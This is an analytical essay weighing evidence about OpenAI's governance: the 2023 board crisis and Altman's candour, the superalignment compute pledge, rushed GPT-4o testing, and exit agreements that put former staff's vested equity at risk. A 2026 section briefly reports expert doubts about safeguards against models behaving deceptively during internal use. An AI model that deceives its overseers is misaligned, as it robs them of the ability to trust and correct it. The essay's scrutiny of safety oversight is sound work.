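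Taylor and Summers ran the committee that hired WilmerHale. Both had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, and their committee later recommended that the full board endorse his rehiring. A finding of serious dishonesty would have cast doubt on the agreement that put them on the board. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to question their independence, but that he had been too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

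The directors probably had real grounds for distrust. Two senior executives said so under oath, Amodei had reached a similar view years earlier, and WilmerHale did not contradict them. Whether those grounds justified dismissing Altman without hearing him first is a matter of judgement, and no court or published inquiry has examined it in detail.

### Candour and safety

In their reply to Toner and McCauley, published in The Economist on 30 May 2024, Taylor and Summers disputed that safety concerns had made Altman's removal necessary. Kachwala reported in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* that they relied on the WilmerHale review and added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. WilmerHale had concluded that the decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace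 of development, the company's finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners.

Marcus called this a straw man because the old board had never claimed to be acting on an immediate safety problem. It had said it could not rely on what Altman told it, and Taylor and Summers never used the word "candor" in their article. He is right on this point. Toner and McCauley had defended the dismissal by citing the board's duty of independent oversight, and the summary's list of rejected motives does not include statements to the directors themselves.

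He goes too far in saying that Taylor and Summers completely ignored the substance of Toner's account. They answered her ChatGPT example by describing the product as a research project that OpenAI had built on a model already available for more than eight months. That explains why managers might not have thought the launch worth mentioning, but it does not show that anyone told the outside directors. Altman's openness since his return is weak evidence of how he treated the directors who dismissed him, because a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal for lack of candour has every reason to be open with the next board.

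Marcus's objection also weakens the arguments of some of OpenAI's critics. If the board was not reacting to a particular danger, then the crisis was not an attempt to stop a reckless release. Lostri and colleagues treated it as a dispute about caution, and Salib took the resignations of May 2024 as evidence that it had concerned safety all along. Neither reading fits well with what the directors have said. WilmerHale's finding on this point deserves some weight even without a written report, because Toner and McCauley had the most to gain from a safety explanation and have not offered one.

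Safety was still involved indirectly, since some of the information directors say they lacked was about safety. In a New Yorker account quoted by thezvi, an employee stopped McCauley as she left a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there before completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing probably refers to the same episode, so the two accounts should not count as two incidents.

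According to Reuters, Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AGI.

Musk's lawyers made a more serious charge, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and their expert on nonprofit governance, said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he based his opinion on facts that the lawyers had asked him to assume. He estimated his fees so far at between $300,000 and $375,000, The Mendocino Voice reported. Sutskever's memo cannot establish the charge either, because he admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through review.

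The evidence supports only a modest claim about safety. Directors who receive incomplete or false information about safety checks cannot tell whether the checks work, and at least two former directors say they received such information. No public evidence shows that Altman's removal would have prevented a specific harm.

### Why the dismissal did not last

The evidence about power is much less contested, because most of the events happened in public. Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, and Microsoft made the threat credible. It had arranged a new AI department for Altman and Brockman to lead, as Good Morning America reported, and it offered to hire other OpenAI employees.

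Sutskever's deposition shows how weak the board's position had been before the crisis, even though it had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive all along. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and got one only because several directors happened to leave in quick succession.

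Once the board had acted, it had few good options. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, a view he rejected at the time. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he later said he had signed the letter for Altman's return to try to save the company. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but practical obstacles ended the talks almost immediately. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more supportive of the idea than he was. The Marketing AI Institute noted that Toner has publicly disputed this.

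A defender of OpenAI's structure can reply that the directors had enough power but used it badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, and WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. They might have kept more staff on their side by warning Microsoft, checking Sutskever's claims and explaining their reasons publicly. Nobody can rule out that possibility, and it is the best argument against treating the episode as proof that any nonprofit board would have lost.

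The crisis can show that the board lacked power even if the directors misjudged Altman. An overseer has power when its lawful decisions, even mistaken ones, stand until someone entitled to overturn them does so. A judge's wrong ruling, for example, binds the parties until a higher court reverses it. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, and no court or regulator overturned the dismissal. The directors reversed it themselves because staff were threatening to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

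OpenAI hired WilmerHale 17 days after agreeing to take Altman back, so the pressure to reinstate him could not have been based on the results of any inquiry. Even if the directors had good reasons for dismissing him, they would have faced the same pressure unless they had first convinced the staff of those reasons.

A more open process would have carried its own risk. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman, and sent it as a disappearing email, partly because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He may have been wrong, but if he was right, the secrecy that WilmerHale criticised was partly a result of the board's weakness, and open discussions could have ended before the directors voted.

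The old board had some power. Altman had to wait more than three months for his board seat, and Taylor and Summers say the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. But according to The Mendocino Voice, Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left.

The crisis therefore strongly supports a narrower version of the first premise, that in November 2023 the board could not keep Altman out against the wishes of most of the staff and Microsoft. It does not establish whether staff and suppliers with a financial stake could override the board of any similar company. It also did not test the board's lesser powers, such as demanding information or, under the later Preparedness Framework, reversing a release decision. Directors can reverse such a decision only if they know what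 the company is about to release and the test results, so the dispute over Altman's candour matters more to safety than the board's stated reason first suggested.

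## The compute pledge and the end of the superalignment team

The critics' second premise, that OpenAI did not keep a measurable safety pledge, is hard to check. The superalignment pledge specified a percentage of compute, but OpenAI never published the total that the percentage referred to or set a schedule for delivery. People inside and outside the company have since described the pledge in incompatible ways, and under some of those descriptions OpenAI had not yet broken it when it closed the team.

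### What counts as breaking a commitment

Only part of the superalignment announcement was a commitment. A company makes a commitment when it tells people it will do something within its control, is specific enough that some conduct would clearly fall short, and can expect people to act on what it said. OpenAI called solving the problem within four years a goal and admitted that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". Missing that goal would not break a promise, because nobody can promise a scientific discovery.

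OpenAI controlled how its compute was used, and it pledged a specific share over a specific period. In the same post, it asked researchers to apply for jobs on the superalignment team, and some of them presumably took the pledge into account. Leike later told the New Yorker, in a passage that thezvi reproduces, that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool".

A company breaks a commitment if it has not done what it promised by the deadline. It can also break one earlier by making clear, through words or conduct, that it will not do what it promised. Contract lawyers call this repudiation, and the idea also applies to promises that no court would enforce. A company that changes its mind can instead withdraw the promise openly and explain why. That still lets down the people who relied on it, but it doesn't leave them believing that the promise still stands.

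Critics also accuse companies of doing what a promise literally requires while defeating its purpose. This charge is fair only if the purpose was clear from what the company said at the time. Otherwise critics can read almost any purpose into a promise afterwards.

### Twenty units out of a hundred

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Three weeks later, in *24*, an episode of his podcast on AI alignment research, Filan (2023) asked Leike whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it acquired more compute. Leike said it depended on how things went. He explained that "secured to date" meant all the compute OpenAI could use at that moment plus everything it had ordered.

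The pledge therefore referred to a total that OpenAI had fixed by July 2023. Suppose the machines in that total could do 100 units of computing in a year. One of the sources in Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, the Fortune report of 21 May 2024, said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate its 20 percent, and offered three possibilities. The amounts they imply are very different:

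| Reading of the pledge | Total by July 2027 | Due by mid-May 2024, after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 80 units | about 17 units |
| 20 units in all, spread evenly at 5 a year | 20 units | about 4 units |
| 20 units in all, with 1 or 2 a year until the fourth year | 20 units | 1 to 2 units |

In the first reading, compute means machines, and OpenAI could lend researchers a fifth of them every year without using them up. This is a natural reading because a company secures machines rather than calculations. In the other two, the pledge is a budget that researchers can use only once. The wording is consistent with all three readings, so the calculations below use the 20-unit budget, which is more favorable to OpenAI.

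None of the three readings entitles researchers to a fifth of the compute OpenAI bought later. The promised amount is fixed, so the promise becomes easier to keep as the company grows. If OpenAI's capacity grew to 400 units a year, 20 units would be 5 percent of one year's computing. At 1,000 units a year, they would be 2 percent.

Many people thought OpenAI had promised more than this. Leike himself described the pledge loosely at the launch, writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", so readers could easily think OpenAI meant compute it would secure over the following four years. In 2026, Tech Brew still described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

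The research plan gives some support to the third reading, with almost no compute until the fourth year, though that reading sounds like a legal evasion. OpenAI planned to do the heaviest computing only after it had built its automated alignment researcher. Leike told Filan that the plan left roughly two years for the research problems, after which most of the work would be engineering. He also said that the team still had a lot to learn about using the compute well, and that it might need much less than the full amount or a lot more. Some of the machines were still on order. One would expect such a plan to start slowly even if OpenAI fully meant to keep its pledge.

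But under this reading, nobody could find OpenAI in breach until 2027. Such a promise would have been of very little use to a researcher deciding in 2023 whether to join the team, and OpenAI did not tell applicants that they might have to wait until the fourth year for the compute.

### A team or a problem

A year after the announcement, OpenAI disputed who was supposed to receive the compute. Five senators had written to Altman on 22 July 2024 to ask whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to research on AI safety (U.S. Senate, 2024). They had dropped the pledge's July 2023 cut-off and widened its scope from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general.

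BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company would continue to uphold its compute pledge through safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next* reproduces a similar post by Altman from 1 August, which said OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither man gave a figure for how much computing OpenAI had devoted to safety so far.

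OpenAI is right that it never promised the compute to one team. In the announcement it pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, called the superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected "many teams to contribute". Leike made the same distinction in July 2023, before there was any dispute over the pledge, when he told Filan that the compute was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". The New Yorker and Tech Brew were therefore slightly wrong to say that the team itself would get the 20 percent.

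But Kwon and Altman also described the pledge as being for safety rather than superintelligence alignment, and the announcement does not support that change. In it, OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts on the safety of current models, misuse, bias and other risks. Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current models had spread to many other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, while superalignment had about 20. If the compute those people used counts towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could have met much of its pledge by carrying on as before.

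Altman's version is also larger than the original in one respect. It has no cut-off date, so taken literally it promises a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources. He was probably abbreviating, as Leike had, but confusion about the pledge was widespread by then, and a chief executive correcting the record could have cleared it up with a few more words.

### What the team received

Kahn's half a dozen sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent of the July 2023 total. By their account, OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular budget was far below the promised level. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, or extra access to chips for new projects, but senior managers routinely turned the superalignment team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among the others involved in the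 decisions.

The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

All the sources were anonymous and said they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both. Five said the problems grew worse after the board crisis, but one said they began in the team's first days. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. When OpenAI answered the senators two months later, it disputed what it had promised but did not say that the team had been well supplied with compute. That makes the sources' account of the shortage more believable.

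However, their main finding does not show that OpenAI was late, because that depends on how much compute the team actually received. A team that had received 4 of the 100 units after ten months would also have been far below 20 percent, but it would have been on time under the even schedule.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1 and 2 percent "of the company's compute". As thezvi quotes it, this is a share of OpenAI's compute in general, while the pledge was for 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. On the even schedule, the team would have received 5 units a year. For 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute to equal that, the company would have needed an average capacity of 250 to 500 units a year during the team's ten months.

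That is possible but seems unlikely. OpenAI would have had to run two and a half to five times the July 2023 total almost immediately, and that total already included machines it had only ordered. Its working capacity in the first months may well have been below 100 units. So if the four people were right, the team was probably well short of even the 5-a-year schedule, but roughly on track under the schedule that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year. Kahn's source had used the same range, "1% or 2%", to illustrate that schedule two years earlier. The match may be a coincidence, but the two reports may also share a source, so they should not count as fully independent.

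A percentage also doesn't measure the quality of the hardware. A researcher on the team told the New Yorker that most of the team's compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. Team members believed the company was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

### Whether OpenAI broke its word

The refused requests count against OpenAI more than the percentages do. The team asked for more compute and managers said no, so the low share in the first year can't be explained by the team being slow to find uses for it. Yet in July 2023, Leike had been fairly confident that the team could get more than 20 percent if it found a good way to use the full amount and needed more.

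Kahn's sources knew of no plan to supply the compute later, and OpenAI could easily have told the team if it had one. Managers might still have acted in good faith, refusing a request one quarter because they had to ration chips but intending to supply the compute in 2026.

The New Yorker also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said this, at least one senior executive did not regard the pledge as binding, and OpenAI had not told the public. Her reported view is also hard to reconcile with Leike's earlier explanation of the number to Filan. He said OpenAI wanted a share large enough to show that it was serious, but not so large that people would doubt it could realistically deliver it while still developing frontier models. Either the executives disagreed from the start or some of them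 changed their minds within months. The account rests on one reported conversation, and Leike now works for a competitor.

The evidence supports a narrower premise than the one critics use. OpenAI probably gave the superalignment team far less compute than it had led the team's members to expect, and refused when they asked for more. No public evidence shows that it broke the pledge as written, which runs for four years, until July 2027, and covers other teams' work on the problem. If OpenAI's compute has grown many times over since 2023, the company could supply the rest of the pledged compute from a small share of what it now has, and may have done so already. Outsiders cannot tell, because nobody has published how much of the company's compute goes to superintelligence alignment.

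The premise is thus weakest in claiming that the pledge was measurable. OpenAI gave a percentage but not the total compute, the schedule or the list of work that would count, and checking the pledge requires all three. These omissions help OpenAI answer the charge that it broke a clear promise, but they do not support the argument that voluntary pledges let the public hold companies to account.

The delay also did harm, even if OpenAI eventually supplies all the compute it pledged. The pledge was meant to help researchers find ways to control superintelligent systems before anyone built them, and OpenAI had written that such systems could arrive within the decade. Compute delivered in 2027 would leave researchers less time for that work than compute delivered in 2023.

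### Closing the team

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the superalignment team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Publicly, it said it was integrating them more deeply into its research. Both descriptions can be true, and large companies often decide that specialists are more useful spread among the teams they are meant to influence. Leike himself had told Filan that one reason to do alignment research at OpenAI was the chance to work closely with its other teams.

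Closing the superalignment team did not by itself break OpenAI's pledge, because the company had promised the compute for work on superalignment, which other teams could continue. The closure would have broken the pledge only if OpenAI also gave up that work, or moved the researchers and their compute to something else without ever replacing them.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's safety priorities changed. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn interpreted this as favouring tests of models already under development over theoretical work on making future, more powerful models safe. That approach to AI safety is defensible, and it might have been a good reason to withdraw the pledge openly. OpenAI instead told the senators that it was keeping the pledge, which it described broadly enough to include the new priorities.

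In 2026, the New Yorker's reporters asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction. A company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew, which also quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A confused representative's answer is weak evidence of what the company's researchers work on, but if the integration had gone as OpenAI described, its staff would probably have known which researchers to contact.

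The dissolution also made the pledge harder to check. The superalignment team had known how much compute it requested and received, and most of what the public knows about the shortage comes from people close to the team. Leike had also told Filan that if the team missed its four-year goal, "we have to tell the public". Once the researchers were scattered among other groups, no single team could track the compute or report a missed goal.

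OpenAI later closed two more teams with related purposes. In October 2024 it disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), an online essay, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI confirmed it had disbanded its mission alignment team after sixteen months and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The essay calls this team the successor to superalignment, which is doubtful because, by the essay's own dates, OpenAI formed it about five months after closing the superalignment team.

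OpenAI had not publicly pledged compute to either group, so closing them did not break a promise like the one it made in July 2023. Critics can still fairly cite the closures as evidence that safety teams at OpenAI tended not to last, which matters for how far outsiders should rely on such a team as a safeguard.

### The testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI seems to have done what it literally promised with GPT-4o, and the dispute is over whether that was enough. It released the model, which handles text, sound and images, in May 2024, the same week that Sutskever and Leike left. The release was an early test of the Preparedness Framework and its limit on the risk scores of released models.

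In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed this testing into a single week. Three people said safety staff had felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one*. The company had sent out launch party invitations before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the sources said.

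A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team confirmed part of this, saying that the staff had completed the tests but on a compressed timetable. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* reports that the same person called it "just not the best way to do it" and said the team was rethinking its approach. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that a company spokesman admitted the launch had been stressful for the safety staff but denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

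OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, nearly three months after the launch, gives the company's own record of the tests. More than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, tried versions of the model from early March to late June. So GPT-4o had much more than a week of testing overall, and the complaint in the Post applies to the tests for catastrophic risk. But some of the outside testing took place after the public had access to the model.

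As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI kept the literal terms of its promises. Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the White House commitments set a minimum time for testing, and the commitment to publish safety reports had no deadline. Staff ran the tests, and OpenAI rated the model within the limit for release.

The purpose of the tests was also clear from the start, because a rule against releasing models that score too high is pointless unless a bad score can stop a release. The party invitations suggest that managers did not expect that to happen, but companies have to plan launches in advance and can cancel a party. OpenAI may also have had good technical reasons to expect GPT-4o to pass. The invitations would be damning if managers had been ready to ignore a bad result, but because the model passed, nobody found out whether they were.

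It matters more whether a week was long enough to find a problem if there was one. The member of the Preparedness team, who had first-hand knowledge and was speaking against the company's interest, evidently had doubts. These facts are better established than those about the compute, because a current employee and a company spokesman each conceded part of the story. But they establish a smaller failure, in that OpenAI rushed a process it had promised to carry out and had left itself free to decide how long that process should take.

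### The same dispute in 2026

In 2026, experts accused OpenAI of breaching its own safety policy. When OpenAI rates a model as high-risk in cybersecurity, the policy calls for several protections, including safeguards against the model behaving deceptively while staff use it heavily inside the company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put these in place, and that others had made a similar accusation in February. If they are right, OpenAI failed to do something its own rules required, a clearer breach than the compute shortage or the hurried tests.

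Later in the year Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because they give access to only some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's promise. In 2024 it had answered the senators in much the same way, by measuring itself against a more convenient version of what it had promised.

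The agreements are only a first phase, and OpenAI may still widen the access. They give outsiders a means of verification, which the compute pledge lacked. Apollo Research, one of the four, will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how any removals limit its conclusions.

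## Exit agreements that put vested equity at risk

The critics' third premise, that OpenAI's contracts discouraged insiders from speaking out, has better evidence than the first two. Accounts of the board crisis and the compute shortage depend heavily on memory and anonymous sources, but the exit terms are in documents that OpenAI's executives signed. Outsiders can learn little from these documents about how well OpenAI tested its models or supplied its researchers. They matter mainly because they change what anyone can conclude from the silence of former staff.

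### How the agreements worked

Equity often made up most of OpenAI employees' expected pay, according to Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of the company's documents. People who leave a listed company such as Google can sell their shares on the stock market. OpenAI was private, so its former employees had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for staff to sell their equity. They needed OpenAI to let them keep their equity and then to let them sell it.

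The documents show how OpenAI used that position:

1. The incorporation documents of the holding company that handled the equity made it conditional. A former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose all vested equity. A release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past disputes.
2. When someone left, OpenAI sent a separation letter that repeated the 60-day condition in plain language.
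3. The agreement that OpenAI then asked people to sign went well beyond a release, adding the lifelong ban on criticism and the duty to keep that ban secret.
4. OpenAI sometimes allowed much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI insisted on the deadline. It told another, who had asked for two more weeks, that refusing to sign could affect the equity.
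5. One former employee still declined and sought legal advice. OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed.

Under that last threat, a person could own equity worth millions of dollars on paper and be unable to sell it. The incorporation documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell. They also let the company reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

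OpenAI might not have been able to enforce the promise of silence. Under general contract law, a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, and OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned. The company could have answered that the equity had always been conditional on a release. But someone with a week to decide and millions of dollars at stake had little reason to test this in court, and most of the former employees signed.

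### Altman's denial and the signatures

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) first described the terms on 17 May. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, and said of the practice, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

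Four days later Vox published the incorporation documents. Altman had signed them on 10 April 2023, and his name, the only one on the signature page, appeared there three times. The signatures make him responsible for the terms, and he accepted that responsibility. They do not prove that he knew about the terms, because chief executives often sign long legal documents drafted by other people without reading every clause. Gizmodo therefore went a little too far in taking the documents as a sign that he had known. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, the company did not answer directly.

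The evidence against Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is stronger. He had signed the separation letter, which states the 60-day condition in a single sentence. In a message to staff, he wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier. So even by his account, people at OpenAI knew about the problem for weeks before Piper's article, while former employees were still silent because of it.

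Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman may well have told the truth about what he knew, but senior executives had signed documents at every stage of the process.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the company's spokesperson said the statement "reflects reality".

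By 22 May the company had apologised and said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. It also released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, unless the agreement was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

Nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI ever took anyone's equity, but this is a poor defence of the agreements, since a company does not need to carry out a threat that works. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, believing that he was giving up his equity. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) value that equity at nearly $2 million and write that OpenAI backed down because of the press coverage.

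The exception for mutual agreements may also have been important, because senior people are more likely to negotiate their own exit terms and often know the most. OpenAI could have released them too, by waiving its right to their silence while still honoring its own obligations to them.

The company was vaguer about share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This would reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but not someone who had refused to sign or had criticised OpenAI. Vox noted that the company had not promised to stop excluding those people from sales.

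OpenAI corrected most of the problem within a week, without a court order or a new law, which is a fair point in favor of voluntary governance. But OpenAI acted only after a former employee had risked a fortune and a journalist had seen the documents. By then the provision had existed for about five years, and the secrecy clause had made it unlikely that outsiders would find out.

### How much silence proves

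A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence, such as the silence of former staff, supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose the claim is that OpenAI had no serious safety problems, and the evidence is that no former employee has complained in public. If there were no problems, silence would be very likely but not certain, because people sometimes complain without good reason. If there were problems, the probability of silence would depend on what it cost to speak. With some invented but reasonable numbers, the calculation runs as follows:

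| | Without the agreements | With the agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of silence if there are problems | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability of silence if there are none | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of "no problems" | 0.95 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.2 to 1 | 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.06 to 1 |
| Confidence in "no problems" after silence, starting from 50 percent | 76 percent | 51 percent |

Silence from former staff would be moderately reassuring without the agreements, but with them it is almost no evidence that all is well, because former staff would probably have kept quiet either way. The result does not depend much on the exact figures. The agreements would presumably deter unfounded complaints too, but raising 0.95 to 0.99 in the second column to account for this only changes the ratio to 1.1 to 1.

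The ban on criticism deprived the public of information. The secrecy clause, which banned any mention of the agreements, did separate harm by keeping people from realising that anything was missing. An outsider who had never heard of the agreements would have used the first column when the second was correct, and would have been 76 percent confident when the evidence justified 51 percent.

Critics can also make too much of the silence. The ratio is above 1 in both columns, so the lack of complaints is not evidence that OpenAI was hiding something. The agreements bound people only when they left. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online essay from May 2024, many current employees did not know about them, so their silence needs another explanation, such as ordinary confidentiality rules, fear for their jobs, or a belief that nothing was seriously wrong.

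After OpenAI released its former staff, their silence should have become more informative, but only if outsiders knew who was free to speak. The essay noted how few people had confirmed their release. Its title comes from the warrant canary, a notice in which an internet company states that it has never received a secret order to hand over customers' data. If the company receives such an order, it takes down the notice, and readers can infer what happened without the company breaking the law. Former employees could similarly state publicly that they were free to criticise OpenAI. Readers could then give more weight to their silence than to that of former employees who had made no such statement.

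### Aggressive lawyers or neglect of safety

A defender of OpenAI could accept all this and still object that harsh exit terms show only that the company had aggressive lawyers. Corporate lawyers seek as much protection for their client as they can get, and may never ask whether it is too much. The ban covered all criticism, including complaints unrelated to safety. The equity provision dated from 2019, four years before the superalignment pledge, so OpenAI's leaders cannot have invented it to hide the troubles of 2023 and 2024.

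Anthropic's record gives the objection some support. Neel Nanda, who left in mid-2022 after six months there, confirmed that his separation agreement contained a concealed non-disparagement clause. If a company founded by people who wanted more caution than OpenAI also used secret agreements like this, the agreements alone are weak evidence that a company neglects safety.

But Anthropic offered Nanda a cash payment for signing, and he had no equity to lose. He could have refused and kept everything he had already earned, though he later wrote that he had not seriously considered this and had undervalued his freedom to speak. An offer of extra money also makes silence more likely, but probably by less than a threat to someone's savings. If it raised the probability of silence about real problems from 0.3 to 0.5, for example, silence would still favour "no problems" by 1.9 to 1.

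An Anthropic cofounder replied that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity. It had routinely included the terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had since decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June 2024. Anyone who had signed them could now say so, and the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns, although it would continue to honour mutual agreements. Anthropic released Nanda from his own agreement when he asked.

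The cofounder also said some of the earlier agreements were unclear about whether people could reveal them. That is hard to reconcile with Nanda's account, in which the company also had to release him from a non-disclosure clause. Anthropic began cleaning up its agreements two weeks after Piper's first article, so its mission was probably not the only reason for the timing.

Habit is a much weaker explanation for OpenAI's threat to vested equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual". When a former employee resisted, someone at the company replaced one threat with another, which also looks more deliberate than careless.

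Still, the objection largely holds against inferring OpenAI's safety priorities directly from the exit terms, since a company can treat departing staff ruthlessly and test its models with great care. Piper complained more narrowly that OpenAI had claimed to welcome outside oversight while preventing the people who knew most from talking to outsiders. The agreements are good evidence of that inconsistency, whether or not anyone intended it.

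The objection does not make former employees' silence more informative, because a clause that keeps people quiet has the same effect whatever its author intended. A safety researcher who resigned in protest still could not explain why without risking their vested equity. However, no public evidence identifies a particular danger that went unreported because of the agreements.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

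In July 2024 the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter dated 1 July to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. The letter referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed and asked the agency to swiftly enforce the rules against agreements that keep people from going to regulators.

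The main rule at issue is 21F-17. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that the rule forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The charge was more serious than the one in Vox because a company may often lawfully ask former staff not to criticise it in public, but it may not stop them from reporting to the SEC.

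Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, obtained the letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. He wanted answers by 15 August.

Grassley also said that OpenAI's practices appeared to discourage people from claiming whistleblower awards they were due. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in a case where the penalties exceed $1 million. An agreement that makes someone give up this award can leave them legally free to report but with much less reason to take the risk.

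No outcome of the complaint appears to have become public by late 2026. This does not clear OpenAI, because the SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential and can close them without an announcement. Debevoise wrote in March 2026 that the agency was also putting less emphasis on enforcing Rule 21F-17. The SEC still enforced the rule in May 2026, when it penalised the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that made former staff give up whistleblower awards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

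Even a successful complaint would have helped only some of the people the agreements affected. The rule protects reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law, so it would not have protected a researcher who wanted to tell a newspaper that a model was dangerous.

### Whistleblower law since 2024

The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter had complained that ordinary whistleblower law was of little use to them, and Sayidali and colleagues explain why. The United States has no single whistleblower law. One federal act protects only government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Private-sector workers are generally protected only if they report a particular kind of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal conduct.

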